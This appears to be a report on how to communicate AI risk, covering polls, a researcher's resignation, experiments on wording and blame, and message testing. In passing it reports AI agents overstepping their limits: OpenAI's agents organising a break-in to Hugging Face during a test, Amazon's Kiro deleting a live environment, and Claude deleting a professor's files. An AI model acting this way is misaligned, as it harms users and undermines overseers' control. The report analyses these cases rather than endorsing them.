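The magazine's headline that these voters "don't care" overstates the result. Someone who must choose two issues may pick the rent and a parent's medical bills and still care about AI. But a candidate deciding what to campaign on will look at the 6%. The figure predates the events of the summer and September, so anyone writing a warning now should ask again rather than quote it as current.

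Part of the gap is probably explained by people expecting AI to affect society more than their own lives. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), a survey of 1,099 adults from 31 March to 2 April, 61% said AI would affect society a lot, but only 19% said it would affect their own life a lot. Similarly, 64% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, while 36% of employed people were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay. Eom and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked about risk, which 49% rated as very or extremely high for society and 24% for themselves.

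Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, expects opinion to move fast once the danger reaches people's own lives. He compares this to what happened with abortion. Ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular beforehand, but polls did not show how much it would hurt Republicans politically until the Supreme Court did it.

Data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, fit his argument. Annenberg interviewed people in early 2026 and again in June and July, with 1,241 taking part both times. In the full samples, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share expecting AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The Associated Press interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay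 and Sanders, 2026). His main worry was also close to home. He feared losing his job, and he could picture self-driving trucks running day and night on Interstate 35.

Communicators therefore have limited room to raise concern about AI further among American liberals, but as of June they still had almost the whole electorate to persuade that the issue was salient.

### What people think AI is, and whether they think anyone can steer it

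Quinnipiac's September poll asked Americans to choose between the two dangers that this report compares. 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. The poll followed widely reported warnings about rogue agents. An audience can therefore be worried about its survival and still mostly expect people to cause the harm. The result suggests that a warning about AI acting by itself needs more explanation, but it does not establish that a warning about human misuse would persuade more people.

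Many people also believe that AI cannot act by itself. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 41.5% at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and 33% disagreed. Yet 65% agreed that the systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions. Since 41.5% and 65% add up to more than 100%, some respondents must have agreed with both statements. The questionnaire had just told respondents that generative AI "is a tool that can produce unique and original creations", which may have encouraged them to agree with the first. The survey also took place nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

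These polls measure fatalism less directly than fear, because we can only infer it from whether people support a remedy. Quinnipiac found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Public First found that 48% favoured a pause and 31% favoured carrying on. A fatalist would have little reason to choose a pause, so these answers count against widespread fatalism.

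People can want a rule on AI without expecting to get one. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well. Someone who gives both answers may believe that a remedy would work but have little hope that anyone will adopt it. In YouGov's spring survey, 14% of adults said that advances in AI made them feel overwhelmed and 23% said scared, but people who feel either way may still believe that action would help.

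A communicator who needs to know whether an audience is fatalistic about AI should ask directly. One way is to ask people whether they agree that "whatever governments do, people will lose control of AI", which measures fatalism, and then whether people like them could influence what governments do, which is closer to collective efficacy. Asking how much control people have over AI in their own lives would measure something different, since a nurse may have no say over the software her hospital buys and still be confident that Congress could regulate it.

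### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first large stage of making a model. He wrote that the people who make AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". By 10 September the thread had more than 150 million views, according to Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (2026).

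Coxon gave several interviews the same day, and major news organisations covered the story. Anthropic's head of alignment publicly agreed with him and estimated the probability of the danger. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously. A friend who reports on arts and culture for a local outlet messaged Forlini, who covers AI for *Fortune*, to ask about "the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it". Forlini's main complaint was that Coxon had not suggested anything to do.

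Other researchers had resigned over safety before, but their warnings reached far fewer people. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) argues that the public was more receptive by September because the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs had persuaded more outsiders that AI might concern them. Forlini also points to growing unease about data centres and jobs. If they are right, the thread spread mainly because its audience had changed.

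That explanation is plausible, but Coxon had other advantages. He was an insider, and he had arranged an exclusive story with *The Wall Street Journal* before he posted. Lambert suspects that he also told safety campaigners about his plans and asked them to spread the posts, though Lambert regards this as normal practice and thinks nobody involved foresaw the scale of the response. The episode doesn't favour either framing, because Coxon used both. His posts said that AI might kill everyone and that companies were taking that gamble.

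### Before and after the thread

View counts measure reach, and one person can account for several views. Finding out whether people changed their minds requires comparing polls from before and after 8 September. One starting point is Quinnipiac's March poll, reported in Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). For opinion on the pace of AI, Mitchell's *Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society* (2026) reports an earlier figure from Pew.

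| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| AI is developing too fast (Pew, then AP-NORC) | 63%, reported June 2026 | 64%, September 2026 |
| Liberals concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 42%, 2023 | 61%, September 2026 |
| Conservatives concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | 45%, 2023 | 44%, September 2026 |

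Quinnipiac's comparison is the cleanest because the same pollster asked about the same thing six months apart. It showed almost no change. The large rise on that question had already happened, with eleven points added between April 2025 and March 2026. But the thread was about extinction, so it could have raised that fear without changing what people expect from AI in their daily lives. The second row mixes two pollsters, so it can only rule out a very large jump.

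YouGov's figures are about extinction, and the rise among liberals is much too big to be chance. But the earlier reading is three years old, and concern fell for part of the time since. YouGov (2023) found 43% of Americans concerned in November 2023, three points fewer than in April. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a figure of 36% from a late 2024 survey that asked 1,110 adults a nearly identical question. The rise since then could have come at any point in nearly two years, and the party gap that YouGov found in early 2026 suggests that some of it was under way before anyone had heard of Coxon. The fall after 2023 also suggests that alarm may not last, since it followed a year in which many of the best-known people in AI had warned of extinction.

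Even a perfectly timed pair of polls could not isolate the thread's effect. New details of the Hugging Face break-in were still coming out in September. Pachocki published *An Alien Mind* in the same week as the thread. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for forecasting rapid AI progress, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the day Coxon posted. By 16 September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, along with Elon Musk, had called for slower development. Someone who told a pollster later that month that AI frightened them might have been reacting to any or all of these.

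Comparing people who saw the thread with people who didn't wouldn't solve the problem, because those who follow AI news on X probably differed from the rest before they saw it. Annenberg's method of interviewing the same people twice would deal with that difference. Its second round ended on 19 July, just as OpenAI was discovering the break-in. A third round could measure how much each person's views had changed since then, but the result would still combine the effects of the break-in, the thread and the other warnings. To isolate the thread's effect, researchers would have to show it to some people chosen at random and show something else to the others.

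## Choose who acts in the sentence

Researchers have already run random comparisons of that kind on the narrower question of whether the grammar of a sentence changes whom readers blame. The subject of a verb like "break" or "delete" usually names whoever did the action, and readers tend to assume that the doer had some intention and control. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky, who gave people one of two accounts of the same fire. In one, Mrs. Smith reached for a napkin and "toppled the candle". In the other, she reached for it and "the candle toppled". People who read the first version blamed her more and held her liable for more money. Another team repeated the experiment in 2022 and got the same result.

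### One outage, written four ways

In December 2025, an Amazon cloud service that shows customers their spending failed in one region. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the outage told the *Financial Times* that it lasted 13 hours. They said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and "not AI".

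A writer could describe this outage in at least four ways. Nobody has tested these sentences on readers, so the suggestions about blame and remedy are inferences.

| Who acts | The sentence | Who seems to blame | What remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | "An AI agent deleted part of Amazon's cloud system." | The AI | Fix the agent or stop using it |
| The company | "Amazon let an AI agent change a live system without requiring a second person's approval." | Amazon's managers | Rules on what agents may do unsupervised |
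| The user | "An engineer gave an AI agent too much access." | The engineer | Training or discipline |
| Nobody | "Access controls were misconfigured and a service was interrupted." | Nobody | Correct the setting |

Amazon's statement is closest to the third version, but its remedy fits the second. It required peer review before anyone could access live systems, which changes company policy rather than correcting one careless engineer. Amazon also told CRN that "Kiro puts developers in control", because by default it asks for authorisation before acting. That may well be true, and it also makes the developer responsible for what Kiro does next.

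Amazon had a commercial reason to care about the wording because it sells AI agents to its cloud customers. The same issue came up inside the company after a later set of incidents. According to press reports summarised by Fortune (2026), an internal document first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss them. Amazon said that only one of those incidents had involved AI, and that AI had not caused it.

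### The "Dr. A.I." experiment

Petersen and Almor tested whether agentive language shifts blame from a company to its AI. They recruited 157 students from psychology and linguistics classes at the University of South Carolina and kept the 122 who finished and could recall the main facts. Each student read one of two versions of a story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model released by a company called Health A.I. The model recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold, after which several people go to hospital and one dies.

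In the agent version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the instrument version, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." The students then rated, from 1 to 100, how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were. They also rated their own experience with AI and completed a questionnaire on how readily they see human qualities in nonhuman things.

The average ratings hardly differed.

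| Responsibility given to | Agent version (57 students) | Instrument version (65 students) |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 72 | 69 |
| The AI | 50 | 49 |
| The patients | 43 | 42 |

Many students answered 0, 50 or 100, which can make averages misleading, so Petersen and Almor used a statistical model that relies only on the order of the ratings. They found that students with little experience of AI gave the AI more responsibility in the agent version than in the instrument version (p = 0.032, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 3% of the time). More experienced students did not, and if anything gave it less responsibility in the agent version.

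The results for the company were different. Petersen and Almor report that readers of the agent version held the company less responsible (p = 0.036), and that this effect was stronger among the more experienced students. They suggest that experienced readers refuse to blame a program but still absorb the idea that the company was less involved. They conclude that agentive language is dangerous because it can lead even experienced people to hold AI companies less responsible.

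The data give that conclusion weak support. The company's average rating was three points higher in the agent version, so the finding that agentive language protects companies depends entirely on the statistical model. Experience with AI also made much more difference than wording did. The least experienced quarter of the students gave the AI an average of 60 points, and the most experienced quarter gave it 34. The model's overall effect size was a pseudo-R² of about 0.12, where 0 means it explains nothing. That figure covers experience and wording together, so the share due to wording must be smaller. "Experienced" also overstates how much experience these students had, because the average student rated their own at 20 out of 100 and the most common answer was 0.

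The two stories differ in more than grammar. Only the agent version uses the word "error". It bases the advice on what Dr. A.I. "knew" about its users, while the instrument version mentions the company's data. Even the instrument version never describes Health A.I. as doing the harm. The experiment therefore compared two ways of writing about the AI, and did not test a sentence a campaigner might prefer, such as "Health A.I. released a chatbot that gave deadly advice".

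### Later experiments on wording

Petersen continued the work in a doctoral dissertation, *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought* (2025), which added eye-tracking to measure how easily people read sentences. The dissertation found that agentive language can increase the responsibility people give an AI for good outcomes as well as bad ones. Such language also made it easier to read sentences in which an AI was the subject of a verb normally used for living things. The effects were greatest in readers already inclined to see AI as human, although that inclination had made no difference in the Dr. A.I. experiment.

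A much larger experiment, reported by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, found little or no effect. Americans read seven or eight pages of news and explanation about either language models or recommendation systems. Half saw human-like wording, such as the statement that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". The other half saw the same material in plainer wording, such as the statement that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for various harms, and gave their general views on AI.

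Across 13 outcomes, the pooled results favoured "no meaningful difference" on 12 and were inconclusive on the other. A further group read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI and afterwards had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. So one session of reading could change some opinions, even though changing the verbs did not. Hou and colleagues had 815 usable responses, including 97 from the group that read about catastrophe. They caution that small effects could still build up over years of headlines.

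The two teams' findings may be compatible. Petersen and Almor asked students about an accident they had just read about, while Hou and colleagues asked about new cases, such as a restaurant's chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours. Wording might influence how people judge the incident they are reading about without changing how they judge the next one. This makes the choice of grammatical subject worth getting right in a report of a specific harm, but a weak way to change what the public thinks of AI.

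### Readers who call AI a tool may still blame it

Replacing agentive language with the word "tool" may not move the blame either. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people about a driver whose car had an AI warning system. The system gave advice by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, and the driver either crashed or avoided a crash. For some participants the system was active, and for others it was inactive. Participants rated how much they agreed that the driver and the system were each responsible, from −100 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree).

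When the driver crashed, participants rated the driver 28 points less responsible with the system active than with it inactive, and the AI 47 points more responsible. They still gave the driver most of the blame. When the driver avoided the crash, they rated the AI 137 points more responsible with the system active, and gave the two about equal credit. Yet they consistently agreed that the AI was a tool. It made no difference whether the system spoke or vibrated, so a human-sounding voice was not the reason they held it responsible.

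Longin and colleagues then removed the AI label and gave 194 other people the same crash with an ordinary warning device. This time, responsibility did not shift significantly from the driver to the device. The AI label was apparently enough to make people divide responsibility between the two, regardless of what they said about tools. Longin and colleagues acknowledge that the word "assistant" might have contributed, though they doubt it. In the national survey by Eom and colleagues, many people said AI only does what humans tell it to but also wanted it held responsible, which suggests that this inconsistency is not confined to cars.

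The AI's role in the story matters a good deal. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told British and American participants about an AI that hacked bank accounts, and varied who had chosen to do it. They measured blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What happened | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
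| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

Participants shifted blame to the AI once it chose the method, and giving it its own goal of gaining power did not shift any more. A writer who hints at secret ambitions to make an incident sound worse would therefore add little blame and could make the account much less accurate. Participants also judged people more harshly than AI. When a human rather than an AI chose to hack, the human's blame was 94.

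In another version, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests or ignored their results. People then held the developer strongly responsible and the user less responsible, but their view of the AI barely changed. This suggests that writers can name the company without making the AI seem harmless, though doing so may make readers more lenient towards a malicious user.

### Blame for a past harm is not a sense of control over a future one

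In these stories about hospital patients, bank accounts and car crashes, the harm is limited and already over, or somebody has just avoided it. The reader rates a few possible culprits. A warning that people may lose control of AI describes something that has not happened, and its readers need to judge whether anyone can still prevent it.

Those judgements don't always go together. A reader might hold Health A.I. wholly responsible for the death and believe that no government will ever restrain such companies, or blame the chatbot and think that regulators could ban medical chatbots next month. Petersen and Almor's results therefore don't show whether agentive language makes people fatalistic about superintelligence, and neither do the experiments on cars and banks.

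Hou and colleagues came closer by asking whether people agreed, for example, that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. Human-like wording made little or no difference in the pooled results, though the result for language models alone was inconclusive. But someone can expect humans to lose control of AI and still think that a treaty would prevent it. A better test would change only who acts in a warning about the future, then ask readers what governments and people like themselves could do.

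### When "just a tool" protects the maker

Companies have used both descriptions of AI to defend themselves. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger, Moffatt, wrong information about fares, and he bought a last-minute ticket he would not otherwise have bought. When he sought compensation, the airline argued it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. According to Barry Sookman (2024), the tribunal said this amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal called the argument "remarkable" and ruled that the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

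OpenAI's lawyers have instead pointed to the user. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI's response listed "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT among the possible causes of his death, Gizmodo reported. If a product is only a tool, people naturally suspect its user. Sometimes that is fair, as with the spies who used Claude in 2025. But a chatbot's makers choose how it responds to a distressed teenager, and the sentence "he misused the tool" omits that choice.

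Describing AI as a tool can also hide behaviour that nobody chose. "OpenAI used its models to attack Hugging Face" is false, because nobody at OpenAI had asked for the attack. "OpenAI's staff misconfigured a test" would be closer to the truth, but it leaves out that the agents organised a break-in.

A smaller incident in November 2026 shows the same problem. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He got them back only because Dropbox had kept earlier versions that Claude could not reach (Cross, 2026, *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*). "A professor lost his notes while using software" would be true, but it would not warn others about to give an AI agent access to their files.

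The Tom's Hardware headline went too far in the other direction by calling Claude "rogue" and "humbled" and quoting its apology for "my own carelessness". Chatbots easily produce first-person apologies, so journalists who quote them repeat language that presents the chatbot as an agent. The apology shows what Claude wrote, but it isn't evidence that Claude felt humbled.

### Name the system and the people

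The Conversation (2026) published advice to avoid making AI the subject of a sentence "when it is actually a tool", and to use verbs like "process", "calculate" and "predict" for it. Brookings raises a related concern that "the system decided" makes responsibility look less clear than saying a company configured, tested and deployed the system. This is good advice for describing a program that scores loan applications, but it works less well for agents, because a verb like "calculate" does not describe an action such as deleting a year of notes.

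For agents, it is more useful to separate actions an observer could check from motives the writer is guessing at. An AI can be the subject of "deleted", "copied", "sent" and "broke into" because these verbs describe actions. "Wanted", "rebelled" and "panicked" imply a motive, so the writer needs evidence to use them, such as the agents' written reasoning in the Hugging Face case.

The people then need their own verb, such as "built", "released", "permitted" or "failed to check". It is often best to put the people first and then say what the system did.

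| First draft | Rewrite |
|---|---|
| "Dr. A.I. gave deadly advice." | "Health A.I. released a chatbot that recommended a dangerous cold cure, and one person died." |
| "A cloud service was interrupted." | "Amazon's engineers let an AI agent change a live system, and it deleted part of that system, according to people familiar with the outage. Amazon blames a mistake in the access settings." |
| "Rogue AI wipes professor's notes." | "Claude, an AI agent made by Anthropic, deleted a year of a professor's notes when he asked it to renumber pages." |
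| "AI will escape our control." | "AI companies are building agents that they may be unable to stop. Governments could require proof that they can before release." |

If a user intended the harm, the writer should make that user the subject and put the company in a separate clause: "A state-backed group used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations, and got around Anthropic's safeguards." When accounts conflict, as they did at Amazon, the writer should say who gives each one instead of using the passive voice.

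Headlines rarely have room for two clauses, but a possessive can name both the company and its agents. "OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face" is only one word longer than "AI agents broke into Hugging Face", and readers learn whose agents they were.

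## Choose which danger to put first

A leaflet about AI might open with "AI could wipe out humanity" or with "AI could take your job". Either opening can go with tool framing or independent-threat framing. Writers who open with extinction usually think it is the gravest danger, while those who open with everyday harms expect readers to recognise them, and hope that someone who stops to read about a job or a child will read the rest. Which opening works better is a separate question from the ethical one of whether a writer who mainly fears extinction can honestly lead with jobs.

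### The Seismic message test

The best-known case for opening with everyday harms comes from the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The messages covered jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, with three on each theme. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions. For each question, they picked the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

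Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, so a writer who chooses that theme risks less by picking the wrong one. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, while people aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality. Trippenbach and colleagues describe existential risk as the weakest theme "across all demographics", which slightly overstates their results, because it came last or second to last in most groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

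Researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. It suits a subject like AI because people who rate dangers one at a time can call them all serious, while picking a best and a worst forces them to choose. It is also efficient, because someone who sees four messages and picks jobs as best and extinction as worst has settled five of the six possible pairwise comparisons with two clicks.

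In an invented example, ten people see the same four messages. One simple score for a message is its "most compelling" votes minus its "least compelling" votes, divided by the number of times people saw it.

| Message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI could take your job." | 5 | 1 | +0.4 |
| "Chatbots are harming children." | 3 | 1 | +0.2 |
| "AI could help terrorists build a weapon." | 1 | 3 | −0.2 |
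| "AI could wipe out humanity." | 1 | 5 | −0.4 |

The real test worked on a much larger scale. Each of the 18 messages appeared about 3,500 times, alongside constantly changing rivals.

### What the ranking leaves out

Seismic's test doesn't show that the jobs messages changed anyone's mind, or that the extinction messages failed to, because MaxDiff only measures how messages compare with one another. Some message must always come last, even in a set where every one works. The scores in the table would be the same whether all ten people in the example would sign a petition after reading any one of the four messages or none of them would ever sign anything.

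The ranking also depends on which messages the researchers wrote. With only three per theme, one unpopular message can pull down a theme's average. The mental health average fell sharply because people disliked "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without that message, the theme averaged about zero. Three different messages about extinction might have done better, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few of the possible messages.

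A message can rank first and still not lead people to act. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. A later British trial also suggests that concern and action can differ. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the research group Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 adults in March 2026 and measured their willingness to act after they had read about AI harms. Environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58 and extinction 14. Seismic had no environmental theme, so a message about a data centre's water use might have ranked above its top message.

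Extinction came last in both tests, so that result is less likely to be an accident of wording. The index appears to score each harm relative to the others, since the top harm got exactly 100, so a score of 14 probably doesn't mean that 14% of people would act. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention, but the post doesn't give the number of signatures that followed each harm.

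Other researchers have measured whether seeing a message changes people's survey answers. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) pools survey experiments on more than 1,000 videos about many political subjects. Videos that attacked big companies over AI and promised to protect workers raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. One claimed that AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, then offered a guaranteed new job and guaranteed healthcare. This is some evidence that a message about jobs can persuade people as well as win a ranking, although the promises may explain much of the effect. The experiments also measured support for one party, which a campaign that needs votes from both might not want to raise.

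Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public, and before presenting their test they argue for putting everyday harms first. They regard extinction as a real risk that governments should reduce, but they think people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that they inferred these explanations from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence that they apply to AI.

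Trippenbach and colleagues discuss a case in a footnote that seems to count against their argument. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, influenced public opinion even though its subject was mass death. They reply that nuclear war wasn't abstract to its audience, because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If they are right, a warning about extinction may fail because readers have no real event to picture, rather than because the danger is too large. Writers had few such events to point to in October 2025. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face nine months later, so the ranking might be different today.

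### From present harms to future ones

Focus groups in the summer of 2026 suggest how much a real event can help. The research firm Engagious ran dial tests, in which participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each passage. It held them on 28–29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a warning that goes in this order:

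1. Current problems, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. Emerging problems, with the Hugging Face break-in as the example.
3. Future problems: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, and AI threatening humans by itself.
4. Government measures, such as federal testing of AI systems, compulsory reports of incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

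This order also begins with harms that people cause or permit, then describes agents that did something nobody asked for, and only then presents AI as an independent threat. That could suit the American public, which Quinnipiac found more worried about human misuse than about AI agents.

In the July script, Engagious used warnings from the heads of AI companies as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By August the details of the Hugging Face break-in were public, and Engagious used that story instead. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the future dangers no longer struck people as implausible scaremongering.

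The August script also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Those changes could have caused some of the improvement. Engagious names no sponsor, and its summary gives neither the number of participants nor any dial scores, so readers can't tell how large or reliable the improvement was. The summary also reports no test of the opposite order. The results support telling people about Hugging Face before asking them to believe in a catastrophe, but they can't show that a warning must begin with jobs.

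The July participants supported all six policies that Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. For campaigners who want to win support for a testing law, this result may matter more than which danger comes first, because their warning may not need to mention extinction at all. Campaigners who want to inform people about extinction would still need to mention it.

### The objection that extinction talk distracts

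Some critics think that warnings of extinction do harm by drawing attention away from what AI is doing now. In September 2026, after Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for slower development, Lennard (2026) wrote in The Intercept article *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of existential risk was "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. She thinks the talk is useful to the executives whether or not they believe it.

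The objection is older than these warnings. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article that defends taking existential risk seriously, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The political left is also divided on the objection. On the day Lennard's article appeared, The Nation published *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, in which Futrelle (2026) told readers to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation.

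The objection can mean that people who hear about extinction care less about present harms. It can also mean that newspapers, legislators and funders spend their limited time and money on the wrong danger. Lennard is mostly concerned with the second claim, as is Truthdig's *Discipline and Punish* (2026), which argues that talk of an apocalypse misdirects both opposition and regulation. Researchers have tested the claim about the public much more thoroughly.

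### The Zurich experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run at the University of Zurich with 10,800 people in total. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

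Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years and how significant they would be. If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who read the extinction headlines should have rated those harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the differences between the two groups, in points on the rating scale.

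| Rating of immediate harms | First measured | Measured again, June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18, February 2024 | +0.12 |
| Their likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36, May 2024 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1 to 10) | −0.42, May 2024 | +0.11 |

Five of the six differences go the opposite way from the objection. But testing many things at once produces some striking results by luck, and after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for this, only the February increase was clearly more than chance. The fall in perceived impact, the only sign of distraction in the table, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It disappeared in June, when 4,800 Americans took part, though that experiment was not an exact repeat because half of the May participants were British.

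The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause extinction by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Participants still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than extinction, and that those harms were more likely. A writer can therefore mention extinction in one short article without much fear that readers will stop caring about biased software. The experiments don't show whether years of such headlines would have a different effect.

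### Attention that runs out

A survey respondent can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but newspapers have limited front-page space and parliamentary committees have limited time for hearings. The Zurich results therefore don't answer the objection as it applies to institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes the same point about funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI overlook documented harms.

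*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) doubts a common version of this argument, in which talk of extinction creates hype, hype attracts investment, and present harms go unaddressed. Its simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. But it concedes that executives who resist regulation and recommend self-regulation could well distract from current harms. On that view, critics have more reason to object to the executives' position on regulation than to their talk of extinction.

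Lawmakers have dealt with both kinds of danger in at least one case. In its 2025 session, California's legislature passed the first state law on AI companion chatbots and a law that makes leading developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. One example doesn't settle the question, since other legislatures may have less time or interest. A proper test would count news stories and hearings about present harms before and after a burst of extinction warnings, such as the one in September 2026.

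### Make the opening lead somewhere

Distraction could also work in reverse. Readers who hear mostly about children and chatbots may ask for an age limit on chatbots, get it and lose interest. Trippenbach and colleagues see this danger in their own strategy. They hope anger about everyday harms will lead to broader rules, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability, but warn that campaigns may get no further than parental controls.

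The forum post offers Britain's Online Safety Act as an encouraging precedent. Molly Russell's father spoke publicly about the harmful content that Instagram had shown her before she died, and a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. The law that followed covered far more than the content that had harmed her, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. But it still regulates what online services do to their users, and rules for training a superintelligence would go much further.

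A writer who opens with an everyday harm and also wants action on loss of control should explain how the two are connected, since readers may not make the connection themselves. A natural way to do this is to propose a remedy that covers both dangers: "Companies should have to prove that a chatbot is safe before children use it, and that an AI agent can't break out of a test before they run it."

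Some audiences don't need to hear about everyday dangers first. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues against leading with extinction in public, yet it reports that three staff at the campaign group ControlAI persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures by warning of catastrophic risk. Unlike someone reading a leaflet, a politician in a private meeting has time to ask how extinction could happen and a campaigner there to answer.

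## Decide how much fear to use

The writer of a warning has to decide how frightening to make it, whichever danger it opens with. The same demand for safety tests could follow "AI companies are building systems that they may be unable to control" or "Your children may not live to grow up." Researchers have only recently begun to compare AI warnings by how frightening they are, but they have studied frightening messages about other dangers since the 1950s.

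In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave American high school students lectures on tooth decay, and the most frightening lecture changed the students' habits least. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the defensive reactions they identified: people stop paying attention, turn on the speaker, or avoid the subject by forgetting it or playing it down. Many psychologists came to think that moderate fear worked best, but later experiments gave that idea little support, and most researchers had dropped it by the end of the 1970s. Researchers still had to explain why frightening messages persuade some people and put off others.

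### Witte's model, step by step

The best-known explanation is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992). It builds on Howard Leventhal's idea that a frightened person may try to control the danger or try to control the fear. Leventhal could not say what decides between them. Witte's answer was efficacy. Allen and Witte (2004), in *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur*, describe the process roughly like this:

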